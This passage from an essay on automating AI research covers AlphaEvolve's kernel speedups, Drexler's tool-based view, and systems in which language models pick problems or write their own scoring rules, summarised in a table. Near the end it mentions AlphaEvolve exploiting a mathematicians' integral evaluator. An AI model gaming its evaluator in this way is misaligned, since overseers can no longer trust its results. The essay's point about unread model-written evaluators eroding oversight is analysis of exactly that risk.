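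The gains could add up over many rounds. If each round takes three months and cuts training time by 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years. Hardware and training methods will change far more in that time, so this feedback alone is no reason to expect an explosion in AI capabilities.

But training time is only one limit on progress. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments. If engineers' time is scarcer than computing power, that saving is worth more than the 1% cut in training time. Program search could also be used to find better training methods, one of which might be worth much more than a faster kernel.

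Novikov and colleagues also think that training future models on AlphaEvolve's results would probably improve both those models and the next version of AlphaEvolve. But they report no test of this, call the current gains moderate and give no figure for AlphaEvolve's overall effect on AI progress.

None of this depends on whether any component has a goal. Drexler argued that many loosely connected AI tools could come to automate AI research, with no single system improving itself. He considered this safer than a self-improving agent because people could still see and direct the parts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his report expressed more doubt that this would happen and said that automating every part of AI research would be nobody's first choice.

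Researchers now hold workshops on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, including one at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. When Foom asked the organisers why their proposal hardly mentioned safety, Mingchen Zhuge agreed that they could emphasise it more, but said the field was still at an early stage. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune argues that humanity will build such systems anyway, so people who care about safety should help build them.

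### When a model chooses the objectives

People still choose the problems and write the evaluators for AlphaEvolve, and this work takes up a growing share of the time as searches get faster. If preparing a problem takes four hours and the search takes 24, preparation takes 14% of the total time. If the search becomes ten times faster, that share rises to 63%. Gwern's economic argument then applies to the person who sets the objective, as it did to the person who checks the result. Novikov and colleagues expect AlphaEvolve's successes to encourage people to set up more problems with reliable evaluators, which would give them another reason to automate the setup.

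If a language model picks the problems and writes the evaluators, people no longer set the objective, although the search may still be unable to change it during a run. The objective may also extend beyond the evaluator, because the model could write an evaluator that uses the internet or measures people's reactions. A model that chooses one problem because the answer will help with a later one is planning well beyond the next candidate. People could still test the results, but they would first have to work out what the evaluator was supposed to measure and whether that was worth pursuing.

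Published systems have automated parts of this. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions for training simulated robots and used evolutionary search to improve them. The evolved programs were themselves objectives for another learning system, but the best ones were still selected using a measure of success that people had written.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues went further and had one model invent programming puzzles and learn to solve them. A code interpreter checked the answers. The model earned a higher reward for inventing puzzles that it solved less often, but nothing for puzzles it never solved. For example, a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts earned a reward of 0.75. The model thus chose its own problems, but people had fixed the rule for judging them.

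*OMNI-EPIC* (2024), by Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, comes closest to a search in which language models set the objectives. The models propose new tasks for simulated robots, write the code for each environment and its reward, and judge whether the task is interesting enough to keep. Sakana AI's AI Scientist applies a similar idea to machine learning research. Li describes it as an attempt to automate the whole process, from ideas and experiments to the manuscript and its review.

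| System | Who picks the problems | Who writes the scoring rule | What people still fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | People | People | Problem and evaluator |
| Eureka | People | A language model | The final measure of success |
| Absolute Zero | A language model | People | The checker and the reward for good puzzles |
| OMNI-EPIC | Language models | Language models | The instructions, examples and simulator |
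| AI Scientist | A language model, within a field | A language model acts as reviewer | The field and the review criteria |

None of the loops in earlier sections combines this freedom with an AlphaEvolve-style search on open problems or real infrastructure. The components exist, though, and combining them would take little new research. The people in charge would then control a general instruction, such as "find interesting tasks", and models would derive thousands of objectives from it. Checking a single evaluator, as the mathematicians did when AlphaEvolve exploited their integral, would no longer be enough, because each new problem would come with an evaluator that nobody had read.
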